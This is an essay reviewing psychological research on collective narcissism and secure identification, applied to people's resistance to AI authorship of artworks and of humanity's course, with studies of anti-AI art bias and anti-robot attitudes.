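# Collective narcissism and secure identification with humanity: which attachment to human authorship can be debunked

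## Two ways of being attached to a group, and what authorship by AI means

Social psychologists distinguish defensive attachment to a group, in which people need outsiders to acknowledge how great the group is, from secure attachment, in which they do not. Most of this research concerns nations, but the distinction may also apply to people's attachment to humanity and help explain why many of them do not want AI systems to take over work and decisions that have so far been human.

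Two hypothetical people, Ruth and Daniel, both want humans to keep deciding humanity's future. Ruth is insulted by the suggestion that a machine might do it better. She says humans built the cathedrals and worked out the age of the universe, and nobody gives them credit for it any more. Every headline about an AI system beating the experts makes her angry. Daniel reads the same headlines calmly. He is glad to be human and quite willing to believe that an AI system could design a tax code more cleverly than any committee. He wants people to have a say in how they live, regardless of who is cleverer. Ruth and Daniel would give the same answer to a survey question about whether AI should make society's major decisions.

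Ruth's attitude comes close to what psychologists call collective narcissism, the belief that one's group is exceptional and deserves special treatment but is not properly recognised by others. In their review *Collective Narcissism*, Golec de Zavala, Dyduch-Hazar and Lantos (2019) treat resentment at this lack of recognition as central to the concept. They write that the group's supposed greatness can rest on almost anything, from military strength or God's love to exceptional suffering. Daniel's attitude is closer to secure identification, a confident positive attachment to one's group that does not depend on outside recognition. Cichocka (2016), in *Understanding defensive and secure in-group positivity*, expects this kind of attachment to withstand criticism of the group.

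Real people are less clear-cut than Ruth and Daniel. Cichocka points out that one person may have both attachments, so it is safer to think of them as two quantities that vary from person to person than as two types of people.

### From Fromm and Adorno to a questionnaire

The idea is much older than the research. Golec de Zavala, in *The Psychology of Collective Narcissism* (2024), credits the first extended writing on it to Theodor Adorno and Erich Fromm, two Frankfurt School social theorists who wanted to explain the appeal of fascism in Germany. Adorno argued that people who feel socially powerless compensate by joining something larger, in fact or only in imagination. They attribute to it the qualities they lack, then enjoy those qualities second-hand. Fromm described the same process in the poorest and least respected member of a group, who feels like a worm alone and like a giant in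 the group. He concluded that the less real satisfaction people get from life, the more group narcissism they will show.

Adorno also contributed to the other half of the distinction. In 1950 he and three co-authors contrasted "pseudo-patriotism", an uncritical attachment that comes with rejection of other nations, with a genuine patriotism that rests on critical understanding and is compatible with appreciating how others live. Cichocka traces the modern distinction between defensive and secure attachment to this contrast.

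Golec de Zavala recalls that at a summer institute on ethnic conflict in Philadelphia in 2005, a clinical psychologist named David Goodwin remarked that nationalism looked to him very much like narcissism. After that remark, she set out to test what would happen if people were narcissistic about their groups, and in 2009 she, Cichocka and two other colleagues published the Collective Narcissism Scale. Golec de Zavala took statements from existing questionnaires about individual narcissism and, where it made sense, replaced the self with the group. For example, a statement about insisting on the respect due to me became one about insisting on the respect due to my group.

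Respondents think of a group and rate from 1 to 6 how much they agree with nine statements about it. Shorter versions use five or three statements. One statement is about getting angry when others criticise the group, another is about never being satisfied until the group gets all it deserves, and a third is about how few people seem to understand the group's importance. The first tests used 263 students in the United States, 47 in the United Kingdom and 401 in Poland. According to Cichocka, answers to the nine statements are consistent enough to count as one measure, whether the group is a nation, a religion or the students of a university.

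Most of these statements involve an outsider who criticises the group or fails to notice it. Measures of in-group satisfaction don't need an outsider, because respondents report only how happy and proud they are to belong to a group they think valuable. Daniel would presumably score high on such a measure with humanity as the group, but so might Ruth, since both attitudes include thinking well of the group. Golec de Zavala and colleagues report correlations between collective narcissism and in-group satisfaction of .24 in an American sample, .31 in a Turkish one and .69 in a Polish one. Because of this overlap, researchers usually measure secure identification indirectly, by statistically removing collective narcissism from a measure such as in-group satisfaction.

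One of the nine statements, that the world would be much better if the group had a major say in it, would mean something different if the group were humanity and the outsiders were AI systems. Agreement sounds grandiose when it comes from a member of one nation among many, but a human who agreed with AI in mind would be expressing something close to the political opinion that Ruth and Daniel share. Daniel could agree with the statement without feeling any grievance.

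### Neighbouring attitudes, and where the two attachments come from

Collective narcissists demand recognition for their group, while individual narcissists demand it for themselves. The two traits overlap only loosely; Cichocka lists correlations between −.09 and .44. Golec de Zavala and colleagues add that individual narcissists do not commonly exaggerate the importance of their groups. They also report that collective narcissism goes with vulnerable individual narcissism, which shows itself as resentment at being overlooked, but not with grandiose narcissism, the feeling of standing above other people. So Ruth need not be vain, and may think rather little of herself.

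Collective narcissism also differs from a plain belief that one's group is superior. The two often occur together (Cichocka cites a correlation of .78 with glorification of the nation among Polish students), but they can have different effects, as a Mexican study from the 2009 paper shows. The United States was building a wall along the border, and Mexicans who scored high on collective narcissism saw it as an insult and were more willing than others to support destructive action against American companies in Mexico. Favouring hierarchy among groups, which psychologists call social dominance orientation, did not make Mexicans feel insulted, and those who favoured it tended to reject such action because they thought the United States helped Mexico's economy.

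The same gap can exist in attitudes to AI. Someone may believe that humans are superior to any machine as dispassionately as she believes that cheetahs outrun dogs. Someone else may admit that machines now outperform people at chess and much of mathematics, and still be bitter that nobody honours the people who invented chess and mathematics.

Cichocka argues that collective narcissism compensates for frustrated personal needs and that secure identification grows when those needs are met. Her evidence is mainly about the need for control over one's own life. In two experiments, American adults recalled events they had or had not been able to control, then answered questions about their nation. Collective narcissism was highest among those who recalled lacking control, and positive identification was highest among those who recalled having it. In a survey of 398 Polish adults, low personal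 control predicted higher collective narcissism six weeks later, but collective narcissism did not predict later personal control. This is decent evidence of a cause, but it concerns nations, and Cichocka concedes that much of the wider research is correlational. Golec de Zavala emphasizes low and vulnerable self-esteem. On either account, collective narcissism depends a good deal on how the person's own life is going and not obviously much on the merits of the group.

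Researchers also disagree about what kind of thing collective narcissism is. Cichocka, in *Collective narcissism as a threat to democracy and social cohesion* (2026), calls it a defensive form of national identity. Golec de Zavala and colleagues regard it as a specific belief about the group, which may shape identity but is not a form of it. The disagreement matters here because philosophers developed debunking arguments for beliefs, and it is less clear how they would affect an identity.

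### Works, and humanity's course

"Authorship by AI" has two senses, and people who object to one may not object to the other. AI authorship of works means AI systems making art, texts or discoveries that people would otherwise have made. AI authorship of humanity's course means AI systems rather than people making the decisions that shape how human civilisation develops. Ruth and Daniel were talking about the second sense.

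*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how control over humanity's course could pass to AI systems without any sudden seizure of power. As these systems replace human labour and thinking in the economy, culture and government, people would lose explicit levers such as voting and consumer choice, as well as the influence they have because institutions need human participation to function. *Position*, the conference version of the paper, argues that the loss could become effectively irreversible. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios and identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as an assumption they share. But the question of who ought to decide humanity's course does not depend on how likely the scenario is.

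People can object to one sense of AI authorship without objecting to the other. A novelist might hate machine-written novels but be quite happy for an AI system to set interest rates, and an engineer who enjoys machine-made music might be appalled at an AI system setting them. The two senses overlap in culture, one of the systems that Kulveit and colleagues worry about. A society that gets most of its stories and arguments from AI systems has probably given them some control over its direction too, though a single AI-made painting would not have that effect.

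Most of the experiments test responses to works, usually by keeping the work fixed and changing what people believe about its maker. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a survey of this literature, reports that people who believed AI had made a painting liked it less, and rated it lower for beauty, profundity and worth, than people who saw the same painting with a human label. Similar effects appear for music and for the credibility of news headlines. *Bias against artificial intelligence in visual art*, a meta-analysis, combined 26 studies of responses to do with knowledge and meaning and found a moderate bias against AI. The size of the bias varied with people's age and the style of the art, among other things. Much of the variation remained unexplained, which the paper gives as a reason to doubt that the bias is a fixed feature of how people respond to art.

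Studies of writing have had mixed results. Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, showed 556 people literary passages by Raymond Queneau and versions generated by GPT-4, with no labels, true labels or swapped labels. The human label gave passages an advantage of 13.7 percentage points. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, gave 254 people a story of about 200 words and found that the label had no reliable effect on enjoyment, creativity, originality or willingness to recommend it. A sample of that size could miss a small effect, but the result is evidence against the idea that people rate any work lower when it is attributed to a machine.

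These numbers alone don't show that wounded group pride causes the bias. The explanations that *Beauty Is Human* collects are mostly about the individual maker: people value the effort behind a work, its authentic connection to someone, and the experience they attribute to a human mind. Only one of its findings, that labels reduced perceived creativity and awe most among people who believe creativity is uniquely human, points towards the standing of humans as a group. Haverals also ran the same test on 13 AI models, and their ratings favoured the human label by 34.3 points, well over twice the human figure. He suggests that the models learned the bias from human culture during training. Language models presumably have no membership in humanity to be proud of, so a judge can strongly prefer the human label without any hurt group pride.

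No study appears to have measured collective narcissism about humanity together with attitudes to AI authorship, in either sense. The nearest is *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), an experiment on whether an AI system persuades people less when they believe it comes from a foreign country. Participants high in collective narcissism changed their minds less, whichever country they thought the system came from. The paper's tentative explanation is that such people are more often narcissistic as individuals too, and that narcissistic individuals are less open to changing their opinions about anything. The result could also mean that they resisted machines as such, but that is perhaps less likely.

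### Debunking, and four answers

Suppose psychologists fully explained Ruth's view by showing that she feels overlooked in her own life, that humanity's greatness makes up for it, and that AI threatens this compensation. Would that give her, or anyone else, a reason to put less weight on her conviction that humans should go on deciding?

A debunking argument would say yes. It is an argument that a belief or value loses its support because its causes have no connection with whether it is correct. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the form, which has two premises:

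- Causal premise: some process X explains why a person believes that p.
- Epistemic premise: X is "off track", meaning that it does not respond to whether p is true.

It follows that the person's belief in p is unjustified. Kahane's everyday example is a doting mother who thinks whatever her son does is admirable, and would think so if he did the opposite. So we can't learn anything about the son from her praise, and she shouldn't keep trusting it either if she comes to see where it comes from.

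The argument is weaker than it looks. It does not show that the belief is false, since the son may in fact be admirable. It also needs more than a psychological explanation, because true beliefs have causes too. The off-track cause must explain the belief without help from anything that responds to the truth. If the mother has also watched her son nurse a sick neighbour through the winter, and would have thought less of him had he stayed away, then her love is not the whole explanation and the argument fails.

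Applying this to Ruth and Daniel takes one more step, because an attachment is not simply a belief. People can be fond of their home town without believing anything in particular about it. According to Kahane, a debunking argument can remove the justification for believing that an evaluative attitude is fitting, though it does not show that the attitude itself is unjustified. Here the target would be the belief that human authorship deserves the loyalty Ruth and Daniel give it.

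The question is whether explaining an attachment to human authorship by its psychological causes discredits it, and if so, whether it discredits only Ruth's attachment or Daniel's as well. There are four possible answers. The first is that resistance to AI authorship is just defensive group pride, and that Daniel's talk of having a say is a more polite version of Ruth's complaint. This is a claim about people's motives, so it could be true even if human authorship were well worth defending. The second, selective debunking, is that people like Daniel do exist, and that the argument defeats the defensive attachment but not the secure one. The third is that the argument defeats both, because a secure attachment to one's own kind also has causes, such as evolution and upbringing, and these have no better connection with what is correct. The fourth is that the argument defeats neither, because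 the case for human authorship rests on reasons that anyone can examine, whatever first led Ruth or Daniel to care about it.

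## The view that resistance to AI authorship is defended group pride

On the first of these answers, what really moves Daniel is what moves Ruth: machines have begun to do things that humans were proud of doing alone. The argument for this view goes like this:

- AI systems do something that people thought only humans could do, such as making art.
- This threatens the standing of humans as a group.
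- People protect that standing by marking AI down. They rate its work lower than they would rate the same work by a human, or they deny that it has the abilities that matter.

On this view, if people react like this to a painting, they will react even more strongly to the idea of AI deciding humanity's future, because deciding that future is a much greater honour to lose.

People seem to rate art by outsiders lower. *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation* (Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel, 2025) cites research in which people thought less of an artwork when they believed its maker came from another country. That research is about nations, and the same process may not apply to humanity as a whole. But an AI system is an outsider to every human group, so the comparison is natural to try.

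### The same picture under two labels

In *Defending humankind*, Millet, Buehler and colleagues (2023) argue that AI-made art shakes the belief that humans are special, because artistic creativity was one of the last things people could claim as theirs alone. Across four experiments with 1,708 participants, people liked the same artwork less when it was labeled as AI-made. The AI label made the work seem less creative, and people felt less awe at work that seemed less creative. These effects were stronger among people who believed that creativity is uniquely human. Millet and colleagues preregistered one large experiment. They conclude that marking down AI art appears to defend the belief that humans are special.

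The paper appeared online in February 2023, so its participants were judging AI when image generators were much weaker than they are now. Later experiments have found the same bias. Malecki and colleagues showed Americans one of three Midjourney pictures, attributed either to AI or to an invented human artist. People who believed the artist had made the picture appreciated it more, by 0.47 standard deviations, a medium-sized difference. In *Will people embrace AI art?* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues had 60 people from a Chinese campus rate 80 AI-generated paintings. Participants rated the 40 with invented human names as more creative, beautiful and delicate, and liked them more.

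The bias also predates the current technology. Horton, White and Iyengar (2023), in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, ran their first two experiments in 2017 and 2018. In one of them, 119 people rated 28 images, half labelled as made by AI and half as made by humans. The AI label lowered an image's rating by about half a standard deviation, although more than 70 per cent of participants said that they could not have told the two kinds apart without the labels. The study's design differs too much from Malecki's to compare the figures strictly. Still, there is no sign that the bias grew as AI became far more capable between the two studies, and one might expect it to have grown if people were reacting to a threat.

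Another of Horton and colleagues' findings fits the pride view better. They asked people to rate two paintings in a row. People rated a second painting labeled as human-made more creative if the first had been labeled as AI-made than if both had human labels. In a preregistered experiment with 789 people, the average creativity rating was 4.85 after an AI-labeled painting and 4.62 after a human-labeled one. In another, with 709 people representative of the US population, the averages were 5.14 and 4.95. The differences are small, but they are what one would expect if people praise their own group more when a rival appears.

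People who have just rated a painting they consider uncreative may rate the next one higher simply because their standard has dropped. If the boost came instead from defending humans against AI, it should have been larger among people who were anxious about AI. Horton and colleagues found no reliable difference, but their sample may have been too small to detect one.

Millet's result about beliefs also has an ordinary explanation. Someone who believes that only humans can be creative should conclude that a picture made by AI is not creative, whether or not she feels threatened. In the same way, someone who believes that only mammals produce milk will doubt a report of lizard's milk, even if she doesn't dislike lizards. Pride may be why people believe that creativity is uniquely human, but that would need separate evidence. The belief itself also involves no complaint about lack of recognition.

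### Robots that could pass for human

People may also rate AI lower because they think, sometimes correctly, that it is worse. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues tried to remove this reason in *Anti-Robot Speciesism* (2025) by asking about imaginary robots indistinguishable from humans. The title adapts "speciesism", which means giving beings different moral worth because of their species. Most of the six experiments present the robots as shop assistants or similar workers, and none presents them as authors, but they do test whether people deny abilities to a machine that seems to have them.

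In the first experiment, 204 people saw a photograph and rated from 0 to 10 how comfortable they would feel with whoever was in it. The average was 7.01 for humans, 5.67 for the same humans described as advanced robots, and 4.30 for actual robots. In the second experiment, participants rated a woman who worked in a pharmacy 8.60 out of 10 for having consciousness and a soul when they thought she was human, and 1.68 when they thought she was a robot. A third experiment added empathy and the ability to experience meaning to the ratings, and the averages were 7.01 and 1.72.

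De Freitas and colleagues trace this denial to biological origin. Participants in the third experiment also rated how much they saw the woman as a living, biological being, and the less biological they thought she was, the fewer of these qualities they gave her. This is a correlation, because the experimenters could not vary beliefs about biology separately from the label. The pattern resembles substratism, the practice of giving AI systems less moral worth because they are not made of biological material, but the ratings here were about minds and service.

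These participants may not have denied the robot anything they should have granted it. They read that the robots were indistinguishable from humans in every way, but all the examples were about how the robots would look, move, talk and work. Philosophers still disagree about whether a machine that does all this would be conscious, and a person can doubt it without wanting to protect anyone's standing.

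The fourth experiment is harder to explain on the pride view. Each of the 200 participants watched a video in which a professor argued either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not, then answered questions about a humanoid robot called Erica. Those who saw the video in favour of robot minds believed more strongly that robots could have them (an average of 6.36 against 3.02) and felt more strongly that such robots blur the line between humans and machines (5.06 against 4.08). They also expected to be more comfortable in a shop with robot staff (5.11 against 3.88) and were more interested in a robot as a social companion (3.50 against 1.87). If people rate machines lower to keep humans special, this group should have been more hostile than the other.

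De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people's preference for robots with human qualities outweighed the threat. The threat may still have been real and may have turned some people against the robots. But a motive that one video can so easily outweigh can hardly be the main reason people resist machines, at least machines that serve customers in shops.

The fifth experiment measured speciesism towards robots by asking participants, two days before the main survey, to rate statements such as "Morally, robots will always count for less than humans". In the final sample of 610 people, those who saw a human employee gave ratings about 0.3 standard deviations higher than those who saw a "robot" one. This gap appeared only among the 65 per cent with higher speciesism scores. Another group rated the employee as a human, then rated her again after being told she was a robot. Their second ratings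 were about as low as those of people who had been told from the start. Low speciesism made no difference in this group, possibly because people disliked having been deceived.

The best evidence that people deny robots' abilities for self-serving reasons comes from the sixth experiment, with 519 people. Participants who read that the robots would work in radioactive mines until the radiation killed them rated the robots' ability to understand harm at 40 out of 100. The rating was 49 for robots that wore out naturally and 47 when the text did not mention the robots' death. Participants also felt less moral concern for the robots killed by radiation, at 35 compared with 49 and 51. The likely motive is guilt. De Freitas and colleagues compare this denial with the way people play down the minds of animals they eat. People can want to feel less guilty about harming robots without being proud of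 humanity.

Only the fifth and sixth of these experiments were preregistered, so the surprising result about conscious robots needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily.

### Whether people feel threatened

Most researchers in this area infer the threat from people's lower ratings of work labelled as AI-made. Malecki and colleagues measured it directly, using statements such as one that advances in AI challenge the essence of being human. Their 470 participants included a group who saw no picture. On a scale from 1 to 7, identity threat averaged 3.73 among people who thought AI had made their picture, 3.75 among those who thought Baker had, and 3.78 among those who saw nothing. So the AI label made people like a picture less without making them feel more threatened. Among the people who saw the AI label, those who felt more threatened liked the picture slightly less, but the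 correlation was only −.12 and could easily be due to chance.

A defender of the pride view can reply that participants rated the picture before they answered the questions about threat, so marking it down may already have restored their sense of human standing and left no extra threat to measure. To test this, researchers would have to measure threat before participants could mark anything down. Malecki's paper also cites conflicting evidence from experiments by Gabbiadini and colleagues, in which music and artworks attributed to AI did increase people's sense that AI threatens human identity. One picture on a screen may be too slight a provocation to show the effect reliably.

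Zhang and colleagues instead created a threat and measured its effect on people's judgements. They told 120 participants that an illustration company wanted to test an AI painting tool. Half read that the tool would help the company's artists with their work. The other half read that the company would consider cutting artists' jobs if the tool did well. Everyone then chose one painting from each of 40 pairs, in which one was labelled as the work of employees and the other as the work of AI. The people who had read about job cuts chose the AI painting much less often, and the two groups' preferences differed by 1.26 standard deviations.

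This is a large effect, and it shows that threat can lead people to mark down AI work. But these participants had just learned that good marks for AI might put illustrators out of work. They could have favoured the employees' paintings out of kindness or worry about their own jobs, without thinking about the greatness of humanity. Even the people who expected the tool to help artists chose the employees' paintings more often than not, so some of the bias was there without the threat.

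The most extensive support for the pride view seems to have appeared only as a conference abstract so far. Wang (2026), in *Defending Human Identity*, reports ten studies of zero-sum beliefs, the belief that whatever AI gains, humans lose. According to the abstract, these beliefs cause aversion to AI by making it seem a greater threat to human identity, and people respond by denying that AI is competent and refusing to identify with it. The effect is stronger when AI is superior and when humans and AI share the task, and weaker when the task is dangerous. The studies cover nearly the whole argument for the pride view, but the abstract gives no effect sizes and does not describe the measure of threat, which is especially important here.

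This matters partly because people can have zero-sum beliefs about several things. Nyilasy, Görgen and de Bellis, in *Zero-Sum Mindsets Explain Aversion to New Technology*, ask whether people think they lose autonomy when machines gain it. Someone with this worry, like Daniel, is afraid of losing control and would still be afraid if AI systems constantly praised human achievements.

Threats to a group's identity also come in different kinds. Image threat is criticism or disregard that lowers the group's standing in others' eyes. Distinctiveness threat is the sense that what sets one's group apart is being blurred or lost. The Mexican study of the border wall suggests that collective narcissists react mainly to image threat, whereas the measures that De Freitas, Malecki and their colleagues used are about distinctiveness. People may respond to distinctiveness threat by changing their idea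 of what sets humans apart. For example, when robots seem agentic, some people start to treat agency as less important to being human.

A secure attachment does not protect people from distinctiveness threat. Speakers of a small language can be sad to see it absorbed into a larger one even if they don't need foreigners to admire it. So even perfect evidence that distinctiveness threat makes people mark AI down would not show whether Ruth's kind of attachment or Daniel's was responsible. Only a measure of collective narcissism could help to distinguish them, and none of these experiments included one.

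### Effort, feeling and machine minds

If pride is not needed to explain the bias, the value people place on effort might explain it. In the experiment with 789 people, Horton and colleagues asked how long a painting had taken to make. The average guess for the same painting was 36 hours when it was labelled as human-made and 18 when it was labelled as AI-made. The AI label also mainly lowered ratings of skill and price. When participants did not have to compare "human" and "AI" images side by side, it had no clear effect on how colourful or complex they found a picture. People might be expected to judge a painting this way if they think it was quick and cheap to make. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a proud human would also want to deny that a machine has skill.

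More direct evidence comes from experiments that made AI art seem to take more effort. Zhang and colleagues told 60 people about SuperPainter, a fictional system said to have taken four years and 500 million yuan to develop and to need 30 to 40 minutes per painting. People rated paintings attributed to it as more creative, beautiful and delicate than those of an ordinary AI system, but they did not like them any better, and paintings labeled as human-made still ranked highest. SuperPainter also sounds like a better product, so the higher ratings may reflect expected quality as well as effort.

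*Humans versus AI* describes an experiment by Chamberlain and colleagues that has less of this problem. Participants watched videos of robots physically making art, and their bias against AI art shrank. A robot with a brush looks much more like a human artist than a program does, so on the pride view it should have been more upsetting.

People may also care about what a work communicates, and doubt that a machine has anything to communicate. In two experiments reported in *Assessing Emotion and Sensitivity of AI Artwork* (Agudo, Arrese and colleagues, 2022), people rated the same work as less sensitive and less moving when they believed that AI had made it. Zhang and colleagues found that people paid less attention to the emotions in paintings with an AI label, and that this partly accounted for the lower ratings. This finding is exploratory, because the researchers had planned to compare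 a group told to concentrate on emotion with one told to concentrate on technique, but the instructions did not change what people attended to.

The same thing happens when no machine is involved. A letter of condolence loses most of its value if the reader learns that the sender's secretary wrote it. The secretary is human and may well write better than her employer, and nobody would attribute the reader's disappointment to pride. The reader wanted to hear from a particular person who was sorry. Someone who wants a painting to express what a particular person felt will likewise be disappointed by an AI-made one, however good it is and whatever she thinks of humanity.

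Some findings fit these explanations better than they fit pride. The review *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* describes a study of works supposedly made by a human and an AI together. People found the works more original but less deep, authentic and attractive the more the AI was said to have contributed. Doubts about machine minds would explain the lower ratings for depth and authenticity. People protecting humans' claim to creativity would surely have denied AI credit for originality first. However, the originality result conflicts with Millet's and Horton's finding that AI labels lower perceived creativity, so people may see originality and creativity as different things.

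The bias also seems to depend on the task. Zhang and colleagues had 102 people rate possible uses for new materials, such as making belts out of a flexible resin, and found no reliable difference in ratings between uses attributed to AI and those attributed to people. For ratings of usefulness, the data were about five times as likely if the label had no effect as if it had one. For novelty, they were less than twice as likely, which is weak evidence. Ruth is as proud of human science as she is of cathedrals, so group pride should lead her to mark AI down here too. But she might feel differently about a machine that worked out the age of the universe, which is a much greater scientific achievement than thinking of uses for a resin.

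The wider research on attitudes to AI is also mixed. In the meta-analytic review *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to reconcile studies in which people prefer humans with studies in which they prefer AI. If people had a general need to protect humanity's standing, it would be strange for them to prefer AI so readily in some tasks.

None of this rules out pride. Making AI seem to work harder did not close the gap with human artists, and the remaining gap could come from pride, doubts about machine minds, or an ordinary liking for people. One person could also have all three reasons.

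### From paintings to who steers a civilisation

Even if the pride view is right about paintings, a low score for a painting doesn't show that people who object to AI systems running the economy and the government are hiding their real reason. Participants' lives don't change with how they rate a painting, but people would have to live with the results if AI systems ran the economy and the government. Someone with no opinion about human greatness could still object to decisions that she could neither influence nor reverse.

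The other explanations of the bias do not carry over easily beyond art either. People may value a painting more because it took weeks and a poem more because it expresses feeling, but they don't want a flood warning to take longer, and they may prefer a tax assessment without feeling. The size of the bias in art is therefore a poor guide to attitudes about humanity's course, whatever causes the bias.

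Malecki and colleagues cite research by Kieslich and colleagues in which people felt particularly threatened by AI that makes life-changing decisions, such as whom to hire or who gets a loan. People could react in the opposite way when AI seemed useful and its effects slight. On the pride view, people should feel most threatened where AI takes over what humans are proudest of. Few people are proud that humans decide who gets a loan, though an unfair refusal would badly hurt many of them. This pattern fits a concern about consequences much better than it fits group pride. It still isn't evidence about humanity's course, since a loan decision affects one applicant at a time and a bank can usually reverse it.

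Pride probably explains some of the opposition to AI, because there are surely people like Ruth. But to support the view that resistance is *just* defensive pride, researchers would have to show that little resistance remains among people who score low on collective narcissism about humanity. Daniel would score low, and nobody has yet looked for people like him.

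## The view that only the defensive attachment can be debunked

People who accept selective debunking think Ruth and Daniel have different attachments to human authorship, and that a psychological explanation counts against hers but not against his. People often reason this way about each other. If a man who missed a promotion says his new boss is incompetent, his colleagues take his opinion less seriously than they would take the same opinion from someone who never wanted the job.

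Applied to human authorship, the argument goes like this:

1. Frustrated personal needs, such as the need for self-esteem or for control over one's own life, produce the defensive attachment to human authorship.
2. Those needs would produce it whether or not human authorship had any value.
3. So the defensive attachment gives no support to the belief that human authorship is valuable.
4. Frustrated needs do not produce the secure attachment.
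5. So the secure attachment keeps whatever support it had.

Steps 1 and 4 are causal claims that psychologists can test. Step 2 is the claim that these causes are "off track" in Kahane's sense. Fromm's picture of the man who feels like a worm alone and a giant in his group suggests why it might be true. Such a man needs to belong to something great, so he will find greatness in whatever he happens to belong to. If he needed humanity to be great for the same reason, he would treasure human authorship even if it did nobody any good.

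People often treat a strong feeling that something matters as some evidence that it does. If step 3 is true, Ruth's feeling isn't evidence of this kind, but she could still be right. Step 3 also isn't a reason to ignore her vote, because people are entitled to a say in how they live whatever their motives are.

In step 5, the secure attachment survives only in the sense that this argument has not defeated it. Suppose two thermometers in a greenhouse both read 20 degrees, and the gardener discovers that the needle of one is stuck. She should ignore that one, but she has no new reason to trust the other. Daniel's attachment could likewise survive the argument even if no one has shown that human authorship is valuable. It may also have other causes, such as his upbringing, that discredit it.

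### Low control and low self-esteem

The evidence about these two needs comes from people's attitudes to their nations, mostly Poland and the United States. Applying it to AI assumes that people become attached to humanity in the same way and that this attachment shapes what they want AI to do. Nearly all the links with collective narcissism appear only after partialling, which has its own problems.

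The main evidence on control comes from *Personal control decreases narcissistic but increases non-narcissistic in-group positivity*, by Cichocka, Golec de Zavala and colleagues. In its largest study, which is correlational, interviewers asked 1,083 Polish adults how much influence they had over their lives and how they felt about Poland. People who felt one standard deviation more in control scored, on average, about a sixth of a standard deviation lower on collective narcissism (a standardised coefficient of −.16). They also scored higher on secure identification, with a coefficient of .21. *Superficial in-group love?*, by Marchlewska, Cichocka and colleagues, found the same pattern in a correlational survey of 1,007 Polish adults, with smaller coefficients of −.09 and .13.

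The six-week survey of 398 Poles is better evidence that low control comes first, but its coefficient for collective narcissism (−.10) was barely statistically significant.

The recall experiments provide better evidence about cause. In the first, by Cichocka and colleagues, 105 people, nearly all of them American, recalled a threatening incident that they either had or had not been able to control. On a scale from 1 to 6, collective narcissism averaged 2.66 among those who recalled lacking control and 2.18 among the others. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, and the United States was the same for both. So the difference can't have been a response to the country's merits, which is what step 2 requires.

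However, step 2 has to hold for the whole attachment, and the experiment supports it only for a difference of about half a point. The experiment doesn't show why people who recalled having control still expressed some collective narcissism. Perhaps other frustrated needs produced it, or some people had noticed that foreigners underrate something about America.

Low self-esteem seems to have a similar effect to low control. In *Low Self-Esteem Predicts Out-Group Derogation via Collective Narcissism*, Golec de Zavala, Federico and colleagues (2019) report four correlational surveys, three of Poles (427, 506 and 1,059 people) and one of 472 Americans. Self-esteem correlated negatively with collective narcissism after controlling for in-group satisfaction (−.11 to −.19), and positively with in-group satisfaction after controlling for collective narcissism (.20 to .33). They also followed 853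 Poles for eight weeks and another 410 for about six months. People with lower self-esteem later scored slightly higher on collective narcissism (coefficients of −.08 to −.10).

These effects are small. Even the correlation of −.19 means that self-esteem accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in collective narcissism among people who are equally satisfied with their group. Imprecise questionnaires make correlations look smaller than they are, and people have other needs that these researchers did not measure. But step 1 is the claim that frustrated needs *produce* the defensive attachment, and so far the evidence shows only that two such needs contribute to it.

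Golec de Zavala and colleagues also ran an experiment in which Americans watched a computer game of catch between an American and a British team. In one version, both teams received the ball equally often. In the other, the British players threw it to the Americans three times and then kept it to themselves. The 220 people in the final sample rated their self-esteem during the game on a scale from 1 to 5, averaging 3.51 after the fair game and 2.54 after the unfair one. Collective narcissism, on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged 3.20 after the fair game and 3.58 after the unfair one.

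It isn't clear that low self-esteem caused this rise. People in the second group had just watched foreigners snub their national team, and that might have made them agree more strongly that others fail to respect their country, whatever the game did to their self-esteem. Golec de Zavala and colleagues report that the rise was associated with the drop in self-esteem and not with drops in people's sense of control or belonging, but this is a correlation too. In an earlier study, they tried to lower self-esteem more directly by pairing words about the self with negative words, but participants' self-esteem did not change. So the experimental evidence that low self-esteem causes collective narcissism is rather weak.

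### Why it matters which need is responsible

Researchers disagree about whether the need for control or the need for self-esteem explains collective narcissism. In their survey of 506 Poles, Golec de Zavala and colleagues found that people who felt in control also tended to have high self-esteem, with a correlation of .61. When they took both into account, only self-esteem was independently linked to collective narcissism. They conclude that the earlier findings about control reflected self-esteem.

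This conclusion may be too quick. The questions about control were much less consistent with one another than those about self-esteem (.64 against .90 on the usual index, where 1 is perfect). An analysis that includes two related causes tends to understate the effect of the one measured less precisely. Marchlewska and colleagues suggest that both may matter, because gaining control may raise people's self-esteem, which in turn lowers their collective narcissism. Control would then still be a cause, but an indirect one.

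It matters to step 2 which need is responsible, though a selective debunker might think otherwise because both needs are about the person and not about humanity. Low self-esteem has no obvious bearing on who should decide humanity's future. Someone who comes to want human authorship because of it learns nothing about human authorship in the process.

Lack of control is a harder case. Suppose a woman's landlord, employer and benefits office make most of the important decisions in her life, and she can't appeal against any of them. She knows better than most people what it is like to live by decisions she cannot influence. If AI systems took over humanity's course, everyone might have to live like that. So she may want human authorship because she has learned something relevant from her lack of control. This could not easily happen with national greatness, because people learn nothing about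 their nation's merits from dealing with an unreasonable landlord. The findings about control may therefore support step 2 for nations but not for AI authorship of humanity's course.

### What people say they get from their groups

Another way to study causes is to ask people why they identify with a group. Eker, Cichocka and Sibley did this in three surveys, reported in *Investigating Motivations Underlying Collective Narcissism and In-group Identification*. In the first, 212 psychology students answered about the group that mattered most to them. In the other two, 196 Americans answered about being American and 399 Christians answered about being Christian.

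In all three surveys, people who identified with their group for prestige, or because it let them compare themselves favourably with others, scored higher on collective narcissism. So did Americans and Christians, but not students, who identified because membership made them feel valuable. Secure identification was higher among students and Americans who enjoyed belonging, and among Americans and Christians who said that membership helped them reach goals they cared about. The effects were modest, and the smallest standardised coefficient in the first two surveys was .16.

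In a fourth survey, 1,690 religious New Zealanders reported what they wanted from their religion. Those who valued it for comfort, or for the company at church, scored higher on collective narcissism about their religious group but not on secure identification. Among the 399 Christians, only the link with comfort appeared again.

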